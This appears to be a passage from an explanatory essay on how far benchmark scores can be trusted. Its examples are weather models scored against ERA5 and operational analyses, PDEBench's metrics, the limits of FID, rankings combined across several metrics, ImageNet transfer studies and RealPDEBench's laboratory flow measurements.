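Each model scores better than the other against the dataset it started from, though the forecasts are the same in both comparisons. WeatherBench 2 mostly scores each model against its own reference, which is reasonable for average weather. Gneiting and colleagues compared the GraphCast and Pangu-Weather runs under each reference, and in 29 of 30 cases the difference in skill was at most 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. For record-breaking weather, the two datasets share fewer than half of their events, so scoring each model against its own reference tests the models on different events.

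A learned model also reproduces features specific to its training data. Wessel and colleagues tested an older GenCast, trained only on ERA5, on the weather of 2020. It beat the IFS ensemble against ERA5 but came last against the operational analysis. The newer versions, adapted to the operational analysis, did better against that analysis and lost most of their advantage in the mountains when ERA5 was the reference. The operational analysis has a finer grid and represents mountain temperatures in more detail, so a model that reproduces this detail is penalised when scored against ERA5.

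To break the tie between the two analyses, Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10 percent lower than the IFS ensemble's at 72 hours and 19 percent lower at 84 hours, and GenCast's was 7 and 16 percent lower. These leads are smaller than those against the operational analysis. The station readings are the best evidence of the three because neither learned model trained directly on them, but they are not fully independent, since both analyses draw on the same stations.

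### A recurring error in ERA5

Sometimes the reference data are wrong. In *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast*, Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) ran six-hour forecasts from ERA5 for 2014 to 2016 to study GraphCast's mistakes. At 06 UTC on about 7 percent of days, GraphCast was up to 5 degrees colder than ERA5 over an area of Ethiopia roughly 1,000 km across.

They found that the error was in ERA5. Its temperature jumped on those days while GraphCast's changed smoothly, and cloud, rain, humidity and the temperature higher up showed nothing unusual. If a station has no reading for the hour, ERA5 uses the one closest in time within three hours, and the temperature then can be quite different at 06 UTC, which is nine in the morning in Ethiopia. A quality check normally catches these errors by rejecting readings more than 7.5 degrees away from the physical model's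 first guess. A bad reading that passes the check distorts the temperature map over a wide area, because Ethiopia has few stations and the system spreads each reading's influence over hundreds of kilometres.

GraphCast was trained on these false values and mostly learned to ignore them, although its forecasts over the region were slightly worse. It therefore scores worse against ERA5 on the days when it is right. The operational analysis contains the same error, so scoring against that instead doesn't help. The region covers about a thousandth of the Earth's surface, so the error hardly affects a global average, but it could greatly affect a count of local heat records. Christensen and colleagues saw many other unexplained differences in earlier years of ERA5.

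### Errors that an average hides in PDEBench

PDEBench's reference data come from a solver, so they have no such accidents, but the choice of metric still matters. Besides the usual RMSE, PDEBench reports errors by wavelength and errors in conserved quantities, because RMSE alone can hide large errors at short wavelengths. Suppose the true state of a fluid is a long wave of height 1 with ripples of height 0.1 on it. A network that reproduces the long wave perfectly and leaves out the ripples has a normalised RMSE of only about 10 percent, but its error at short wavelengths is 100 percent. The 10 percent would mislead an engineer who needs the ripples, for example to find out how quickly the fluid mixes.

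Errors in the total of a conserved quantity can also go unnoticed. One network's density might be 1 percent too high everywhere, and another's 1 percent too high in half the cells and 1 percent too low in the rest. Their RMSEs are nearly equal, but only the first network has added mass. If it adds another 1 percent at every step, the fluid has 2.7 times its correct mass after 100 steps.

These extra metrics still compare one field of numbers with another. Wang (2026), in *When Does AI for PDEs Yield Scientific Evidence?*, asks whether a prediction is good enough to support a particular conclusion, and extends PDEBench to measure this. Each network gets two scores on the same predictions:

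- Q is the average accuracy, calculated as minus the normalised RMSE.
- S is the share of cases in which the prediction supports a claim that Wang fixed in advance.

One claim for the shallow-water simulations is that the average water level in a given area lies within a certain range. Wang calculates the level from the network's prediction and adds a margin of error on both sides. He sets the margin from the network's errors on separate simulations, so that the resulting interval should contain the solver's value 95 percent of the time. If the whole interval lies inside the claimed range, the prediction supports the claim. If it lies clearly outside, the prediction refutes the claim. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown".

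Suppose the claimed range is 1.0 to 1.2 metres and the solver's value is 1.14. One network predicts 1.12 with a margin of 0.05, so its interval runs from 1.07 to 1.17 and supports the claim. Another predicts 1.16 with the same margin. Its error is the same size, but its interval reaches 1.21, which is outside the claimed range, so the verdict is unknown. S depends on the direction of the error, its location and the distance to the edge of the claim, and accuracy averaged over the whole field leaves out all three.

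Of the networks Wang tested on PDEBench's time-dependent problems, OmniArch-B had the best Q and VCNeF the best S. In one shallow-water comparison, VCNeF and DPOT-M were equally accurate, but VCNeF's predictions supported the claims more often, by 17.6 percentage points. Wang also extended a benchmark for inferring an equation's coefficients from its solution. Across both benchmarks, the winners on Q and S were entirely different in 9 of 16 detailed comparisons and the same in 4. The other 3 were undecided.

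The size of the disagreement depends on the claims, which Wang chose. The experiments confirm that the two scores diverge mostly when the true value lies near the edge of a claim, so a benchmark with easy claims would produce more agreement. Wang also compares S only with the normalised RMSE, so it remains unclear whether one of PDEBench's other metrics would have picked the same winners as S. Still, an engineer who wants to know whether a flood will top a wall has a good reason to test networks on that question directly.

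### The Fréchet inception distance

Researchers also use ImageNet to test programs that generate images. No single right answer exists here, so the usual metric compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) works in three steps. It runs every image through Inception-v3, an older image-recognition network, and takes 2,048 numbers that describe the image's features. It calculates the mean and covariance of these numbers for each set. It then measures the distance between two bell-shaped distributions with those means and covariances, and a lower distance is better. With only one feature, the formula would be:

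FID = (difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

The real and generated images can have values with the same mean and standard deviation but very different distributions. For example, if the real images' values form a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a generator that produces only images with values of 3 or 7, in equal numbers, gets a perfect distance of 0.

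In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) adjusted the pixels of 512 random-noise images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of ImageNet. The results still look like noise to a person, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs that were not in the reference set (lower is better). The photographs score badly because 512 images are far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features. But artificial data can still score better than real data in larger samples. In a test with 2,500 sets of feature values, an artificial batch with two clusters got an FID of 0.003 and real features got 19.5.

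No developer would produce such noise by accident, but some now train generators to lower the FID directly. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, include two of these in a comparison of generators. They also report two other measures, both based on DINOv2, a newer network for describing images. One is the same Fréchet distance computed with DINOv2's features, and the other is the average distance from a generated image to the nearest real one. Lower is better for all three:

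| Generator | FID | Fréchet distance with DINOv2 | Distance to nearest real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-H/16, trained to lower FID | 0.39 | 124 | 61.7 |
| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 213 | 69.0 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 1.48 | 139 | 61.7 |
| JiT-H/16, original | 1.65 | 80 | 56.6 |
| DiT-XL/2 (250 steps) | 1.92 | 109 | 58.0 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318 | 76.2 |

Training JiT on FID cut its FID by three-quarters but made both other measures worse. DiT and StyleGAN-XL differ by less than 0.2 points in FID, but by a factor of three in the DINOv2 distance. Vashist and colleagues conclude that FID has become saturated, meaning that small FID differences no longer indicate a better generator.

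Their test with real photographs supports this. They scored random subsets of ImageNet's training images against the full training set and got an FID of 4.13 for 10,000 images, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. The score is almost exactly inversely proportional to the number of images, so 100,000 photographs, the sample size used for the generators, should score about 0.4. The retrained JiT has already reached that level, although its images are further from real ones than the original JiT's.

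The case for the replacement metric is less settled. Vashist and colleagues use their own nearest-image distance to rank generators, and a program that copied its training photographs would score perfectly on it. The examples are most convincing where the DINOv2 version of the Fréchet distance agrees, as it does for every comparison made here. However, both measures use the same DINOv2 feature network, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated tests.

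### Combining many metrics into one ranking

If no metric is enough alone, the obvious remedy is to use several and combine them. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat this as an election in which each metric is a voter who ranks the methods. They illustrate the difficulty with three older language models on a logic exam, ranked by accuracy, response time and length of answer:

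| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

On one of the 57 exams in the MMLU benchmark, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote among the metrics gives no winner. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 exams.

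Averaging each method's ranks always produces an order, but the order can depend on which other methods are in the table. On a history exam, Claude 3 Opus was third among 15 models by average rank and GPT-3.5 was fifth. After the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. Adding a model caused a reversal of this kind in 44 of the 57 exams.

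The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no cleverer voting rule can avoid all such trouble. With at least three methods and two metrics, no rule that uses only the rankings can meet all these conditions:

- It produces a consistent order for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every metric puts A above B, so does the overall order.
- Whether A ranks above B depends only on how the metrics rank those two.
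- No single metric always decides the result.

The theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics are more orderly. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting gives consistent results if, for example, the methods can be lined up, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric ranks methods highest at one point on the line and lower the further they are from it. In tests on MMLU, all 57 exams met this condition in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. A benchmark's makers can check whether the condition holds before they publish a combined ranking.

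Another option is to use the scores themselves, not only their order. A weighted sum of scores gives a consistent ranking, and adding a method doesn't change the order of the others. But temperature errors in degrees and geopotential errors in m²/s² have no common unit, so someone has to choose the weights. ImageNet's organisers avoided this choice because their three error measures happened to agree. Rasp and colleagues couldn't avoid it, and chose not to name an overall winner. The main tables in WeatherBench 2 show how far each model is ahead of or behind HRES on each quantity, and readers can choose their own weights.

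## Whether benchmark results hold outside the benchmark

ImageNet rankings mostly carry over to other photographs if the models were trained on the same data. Learned weather models have kept much of their skill in daily forecasting, but can lose some of it when they start from another forecasting centre's data. On laboratory measurements of flows, neural networks trained on simulations had errors up to almost five times as large as those of networks trained on measurements.

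### Conclusions and their conditions

Schools and employers have the same trouble with exams. A high mark in arithmetic is good evidence that a pupil can do similar sums, weaker evidence of a talent for mathematics, and weaker still that a bank should hire the pupil. Validity theory, a branch of educational and psychological testing, asks what else has to be true before a score justifies each conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt it to benchmarks and distinguish five conclusions:

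| Name | Conclusion from a model's score or rank | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | It holds for new data from the same source | The test data are independent of the model and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It holds on other relevant benchmarks | Results are stable across related tasks and data, and one metric is informative about others |
| Conceptualization | It holds for the task as a whole, such as "image classification" | The problem, data and metric represent that task well |
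| Predictability | The best score is the limit of what anyone could predict | The models are varied, the dataset is large and includes the relevant inputs |
| Decision | Someone should use the model for a purpose | The score reflects what users gain, and use is fair and does no wider harm |

The conditions add up, so recommending a model for use requires many more assumptions than making a claim about new data from the same source. Again, a claim about how models rank requires less support than a claim about their scores.

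### ImageNet models on other image tasks

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, adapted 16 networks trained on ImageNet to 12 other image-classification datasets, including CIFAR-10. When they kept each network fixed and fitted only a linear classifier to its output, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new tasks was 0.99 (1 is a perfect straight-line relation). When they trained the whole network further on each new task, the correlation was 0.96. The ranking on ImageNet was therefore a very good guide to the ranking on these datasets.

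Most of the 12 datasets, like ImageNet, are collections of web photographs that researchers assembled to compare models. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) repeated the test on six datasets that people had collected to solve a practical problem, such as identifying animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. Among networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57 to 83 percent, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently mean better performance on several of these datasets. On some tasks, altering the training images helped when a newer network design did not. A conservation group choosing a network for its cameras would therefore need to test the candidates on its own pictures.

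Both studies used networks that had already learned from ImageNet, so they can't show whether the methods behind them would do equally well without it. Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt built ImageNot to find out. It is about as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different, with other classes and web images selected by their captions. They trained six well-known methods, each of which had raised the record on ImageNet, from scratch on the new data. The six ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with similar gains from one to the next, although their accuracy was much lower.

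Six methods can be ordered in 720 ways, so the agreement is very unlikely to be luck. It is stronger evidence about methods than ImageNetV2 provides, because ImageNetV2 used new test photographs but no new training data. However, each of the six clearly improved on its predecessors, so their stable order is little help in choosing between two methods half a point apart.

An important objection is that rankings are stable only among models that learned from the same kind of data. "Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" compares CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's labels. Both classified 76.2 percent of ImageNet's validation images correctly, but on sketches of the same classes CLIP scored 60.2 percent and the ResNet 25.2. ImageNot doesn't answer the objection, because all six methods had the same training data.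 Its result supports comparisons of methods, but not rankings of finished models with different training data.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings much better than claims about absolute accuracy. Even small changes to the images, such as blur or noise, can sharply reduce accuracy. Freiesleben and Zezulka also doubt that the top-5 metric captures what people mean by recognising an image. If the label is "miniature schnauzer", a model that answers with that breed plus a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan is marked correct. A model that names two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign is marked wrong, although all its answers are plausible for a photograph of a dog in a street.

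### Learned models at the forecasting centres

Image classifiers have many uses, so it is often hard to say which one a benchmark should represent, but weather models have a clear use in forecasting. In February 2025 the European centre began running its own learned model, AIFS, every day alongside the physics-based IFS, and it added an ensemble version in July. When it launched AIFS, the centre reported that the model outperformed physical forecasts by up to 20 percent on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. That figure is a best case from the organisation that built both models. The US weather service began using a model based on GraphCast in December 2025.

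The learned models have not replaced the physical system. The European centre trains its current learned ensemble on ERA5 and then tunes it on recent operational analyses (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*). Each daily forecast also starts from an operational analysis, which the physical system produces. Producing the starting states takes about 40 percent of the computing in the centre's forecasting operation (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026, *HealDA*).

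Learned forecasts take much less energy to run. Schloer and colleagues built a version of AIFS for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, which uses about 200 times less energy per run than the IFS. Part of the saving comes from using a coarser grid and 18 heights instead of 137. They tested it on 2007 to 2011, which they had kept out of training. Its probability forecasts were about as good as those of the IFS in weeks two to six, but its tropical temperature forecasts were worse in weeks five and six.

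When two models are equally skilful, the energy saving can determine which one a centre should use, but accuracy scores don't measure it. Schloer and colleagues suggest that this saving would allow ensembles of about 1,000 members, compared with 51 for the IFS.

### Starting from an operational analysis

ERA5 appears about five days late, so a real forecast has to start from an operational analysis. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a model trained on ERA5 loses when it starts from one. Rasp and colleagues found almost no loss in WeatherBench 2. Two studies from October 2026, *WeatherBridge* (Xi, Su and colleagues) and *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues), found clear losses. Schloer and colleagues found that models the centre had tuned on operational analyses lost accuracy when started from ERA5.

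| Study | Learned models | Change in starting data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasp and colleagues | Pangu-Weather, GraphCast | From ERA5 to the European analysis | Scores very similar |
| Xi and colleagues | FuXi | From ERA5 to the US, Chinese or European analysis | Larger temperature errors with US and Chinese data, European data closer to ERA5 |
| Seo and colleagues | Aurora, FengWu, GraphCast, AIFS | From ERA5 to the US analysis | Errors generally larger |
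| Schloer and colleagues | Two versions of AIFS tuned on European analyses | From the European analysis to ERA5 | Some loss of skill |

The starting data probably explain most of the disagreement. ERA5 comes from a 2016 version of the IFS, so it is closely related to the European operational analysis. The US and Chinese services use different physical models and different ways of combining them with observations. The finding of little loss therefore seems sound for the European centre, but forecasters at the US and Chinese services can't rely on it.

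Xi and colleagues and Seo and colleagues both scored all their forecasts against ERA5, which penalises forecasts that start from other analyses and so adds to the apparent loss. Seo and colleagues point out that their result doesn't mean ERA5 is the more accurate dataset.

A forecast's score can depend heavily on the reference data used to judge it. Gupta and colleagues report that the IFS ensemble's one-day forecasts of near-surface temperature have a CRPS of 0.41 degrees against ERA5 and 0.30 against ECMWF's own analysis. They estimate that small choices of this kind can make a system look 12 to 24 hours better or worse, so its three-day forecast might appear as accurate as a two-day one. Forecasting centres needed about ten years of conventional development to gain 24 hours.

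The time of day at which the forecasts started can't explain the losses that Seo and colleagues found. They started at 06 UTC, when ERA5 contains only three hours of later observations instead of nine. Their sample was small, though, with 24 forecasts spread over 2023, while Xi and colleagues started one forecast a day from January to November 2025.

A larger error in the starting map could cause the loss, or the network could be reacting badly to maps unlike those it trained on. Gupta and colleagues separate the two with a simple approximation. Forecast errors roughly double each day, so:

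error after t days ≈ starting error × 2^t

If the starting error is twice as large, the forecast stays about one day behind. If the network also performs poorly on unfamiliar maps, its errors should grow faster, and the forecast should fall further behind each day.

HealDA is a network that produces a starting map for a weather forecast directly from observations, without a physical model. For the 500 hPa geopotential, its maps differ from ERA5 by about 50 m²/s², twice as much as the European operational analysis. Three learned forecast models reached the same error 12 to 24 hours sooner when they started from these maps than when they started from ERA5. The errors grew at about the same rate from both starting points, which suggests that the larger starting error caused most of the loss. But HealDA was trained to reproduce ERA5, so its maps are probably closer to the forecast models' training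 data than a US analysis would be.

Systematic differences between the centres' data also matter. Xi and colleagues trained a network to make each centre's analysis more like ERA5, and left FuXi unchanged. This lowered FuXi's average error over ten days in 17 of 18 combinations of centre and weather quantity, by a median of 10 percent. The conversion uses no new observations, so it can only remove systematic differences between the datasets. Because the reference was ERA5, some of the improvement may come from reproducing ERA5's errors.

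Tuning the forecast model on the new data does not always work. *CSU-PCAST* (2025), a model for forecasting rain, made slightly worse forecasts after further training on US analyses. Its developers suspect that it learned the errors in those analyses. Tuning also ties a model to one data source, as the AIFS results show, and that source can change. The second version of AIFS needed further training after the European centre upgraded the IFS in 2026.

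### Checks against direct measurements

Comparing forecasts with instrument readings avoids favouring the dataset that a model learned from. When Wessel and colleagues did this for record heat, the learned ensembles still beat the IFS ensemble, but by less. Gupta and colleagues compared six-hour forecasts with readings that instruments such as weather balloons took after the starting time. Forecasts that started from HealDA's maps had slightly larger errors than those that started from ERA5, so at least part of their loss of accuracy was real.

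Station readings have problems too. Rasp and colleagues note that some regions have very few stations, the quality of the readings varies, and a station in a valley may not represent the whole grid cell around it. A forecast could be right for the cell and wrong for the station, which would still be an error for someone who wants to know the temperature at that station.

### The AI Weather Quest

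When a model is tested on past weather, its developers may have seen the answers, even if only while choosing a design. The European centre ruled this out in 2025 with the AI Weather Quest, a contest in which teams forecast weather that hasn't happened yet. Each week they submit forecasts for two periods, 19 to 25 and 26 to 32 days ahead. The forecasts cover average temperature and total rainfall over land, and average air pressure worldwide.

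For each point on a 1.5-degree grid, past weather defines five equally likely ranges, from the coldest fifth to the hottest, for example. Teams give a probability for each fifth. The contest uses the ranked probability score:

score = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + … + (F₅ − O₅)²

F₃, for instance, is the forecast probability that the week will fall in one of the lowest three fifths, and O₃ is 1 if it did and 0 if not. The skill is one minus the ratio of this score to the score of a forecast that gives each fifth a 20 percent probability. A skill of 0 means the forecast was no better than one based only on the season, and a skill of 1 means it was perfect.

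Suppose a team gives the five temperature fifths, from coldest to hottest, probabilities of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent. If the week falls in the hottest fifth, the forecast scores 0.77 against 1.2 for the equal-odds forecast, a skill of 0.36. If it falls in the coldest fifth, the skill is −0.47. Even if a team always gave odds like these and they always matched the true probabilities, its skill would average only about 0.08, so small values are normal at this range.

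MicroDuet won the first season, from September to November 2025. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues built the system and describe it in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026). It starts from the European centre's physical ensemble and a version of that ensemble corrected by a neural network. It corrects both using their past errors and the recent weather, then averages the results. It ranked first for all three quantities at both ranges, ahead of the physical ensembles of six forecasting centres, three versions of AIFS and the other teams. It ranked first at both ranges again the next season, from December to February.

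The best entry therefore combined a physical model with learned corrections. Schloer and colleagues entered a version of AIFS that was trained only on ERA5 and makes its forecasts without a physical model. Over 29 weeks, its average skill was slightly higher than that of the IFS. The IFS was better on temperature, the two were level on pressure, and AIFS was better on rainfall in the third week. This is close to their earlier result for 2007 to 2011, when the two were roughly equal, so in this case the test on past weather was a good guide to live performance.

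In the first season, all six centres' physical ensembles had negative skill on rainfall, while MicroDuet had a skill of 0.06 to 0.07. The six ensembles were too similar to show that rain three weeks ahead is unpredictable, since all were physical models with the same kind of correction.

Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar case from sociology. In a 2017 contest, entrants used 160 models to predict outcomes in the lives of 15-year-olds, such as school grades, from a survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average and 1 is perfect, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. The scores may have been low because lives are hard to predict, because the sample was too small, or because the survey missed important facts.

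A live contest collects evidence slowly because a season has about 13 weekly forecasts, and one unusual spell of weather can affect several of them. The contest also scores forecasts against ERA5, so that dataset's weaknesses, especially for rain, affect the results.

### Simulated flows and laboratory measurements

PDEBench's simulated data can't show how well a network predicts a real fluid. *RealPDEBench* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) pairs recordings of real flows with simulations of each experiment at the same settings. Four of its five datasets come from water tunnels and show water flowing past a fixed cylinder, a motor-driven cylinder, a cylinder that the flow shakes, and a foil, a shape like a wing's cross-section. The fifth shows a flame of ammonia, methane and air in a burner. Together, the datasets contain 736 recordings and simulations, each with more than 2,000 frames.

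To measure the water's speed, the team added fluorescent particles about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, lit them with a thin sheet of laser light and filmed them with high-speed cameras. They then used software to calculate the flow from the particles' movement. For the flame, they filmed the light that one of its chemical products gives off.

They trained each network in three ways: on simulations only, on measurements only, and on simulations first and then measurements. The test data were always measurements, from settings that the networks had not met in the training measurements, such as another flow speed. This is a harder test than PDEBench's, which keeps such settings the same. The ten baselines are nine learned models and one older method, and there are nine metrics. The table shows the relative error, which is similar to PDEBench's normalised RMSE, for two of the networks:

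| Experiment | U-Net, trained on simulations | U-Net, trained on measurements | FNO, trained on simulations | FNO, trained on measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cylinder | 21.7% | 7.0% | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Cylinder moved by a motor | 13.6% | 5.6% | 20.1% | 7.2% |
| Cylinder shaken by the flow | 15.9% | 5.8% | 31.0% | 8.9% |
| Foil | 7.5% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Flame | 72.9% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 56.6% |

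Across all the networks and experiments, training on measurements instead of simulations lowered the relative error by 9 to 79 percent. An error of 5 percent on simulated test data therefore does not guarantee a similar error on a real flow. Networks trained on simulations were also much worse at reproducing the rhythm at which a moving cylinder sheds eddies. For the flame, neither kind of training gave usable predictions.

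Several things could cause the gap. The simulations simplify the physics, and the real water did not enter the tunnel at a perfectly even speed. The measurements contain camera noise and omit quantities, such as pressure, that the simulations include. Hu and colleagues tried to allow for the noise and missing quantities by adding noise to the simulated training data and randomly hiding the unmeasured quantities.

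Some of the gap may also come from the instruments. A network trained on measurements can learn the systematic errors of the cameras and software, and the test data contain the same errors. The test may therefore exaggerate how much better such a network models the water itself.

Simulations were still useful as a first stage of training. For the fixed cylinder, the learned models' average error fell from 11.1 percent when they trained on measurements alone to 10.0 percent when they trained on simulations first. Models trained on simulations first also needed only 57 percent as many training steps on measurements to match the best result without simulations. The gains were small, and a few networks did slightly worse. Simulations cost much less than experiments, so even a small gain can be worthwhile.

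PDEBench's ranking of the FNO and the U-Net did not carry over to these experiments, so it would have been a poor guide to choosing between them. In PDEBench, the FNO had a lower error than the U-Net in 28 of 35 settings. Here, the U-Net did better in all five experiments when the networks were trained on measurements, and in four when they were trained on simulations. This may be because the repeating domains in most of PDEBench's problems suit the FNO, while water in a tunnel flows in at one end and out at the other. The networks also differ in size, so the cause is uncertain.

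The ranking of the networks can also depend on how far ahead they predict. In RealPDEBench, the convolutional network CNO did well on a single prediction for the fixed cylinder, but its errors grew faster than the others' when it used its own output as input ten times. *Transolver-σ* (Shangguan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on simulated flow, where the network with the lower error on one step had the higher error later. A new network combining the two designs cut the error by a third on average on five simulated benchmarks, compared with the best earlier result on each, and also improved on earlier networks on RealPDEBench. Progress on simulations can therefore carry over to measurements, even though the size of the errors doesn't.

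RealPDEBench can rank learned models on its five experiments, but it provides little help to an engineer deciding whether to replace a solver with one. Its only conventional baseline, dynamic mode decomposition, extracts recurring patterns from recorded flow and doesn't solve the equations. To decide, the engineer would need the error of a good solver on the same measurements, given the same computing time as the learned model.
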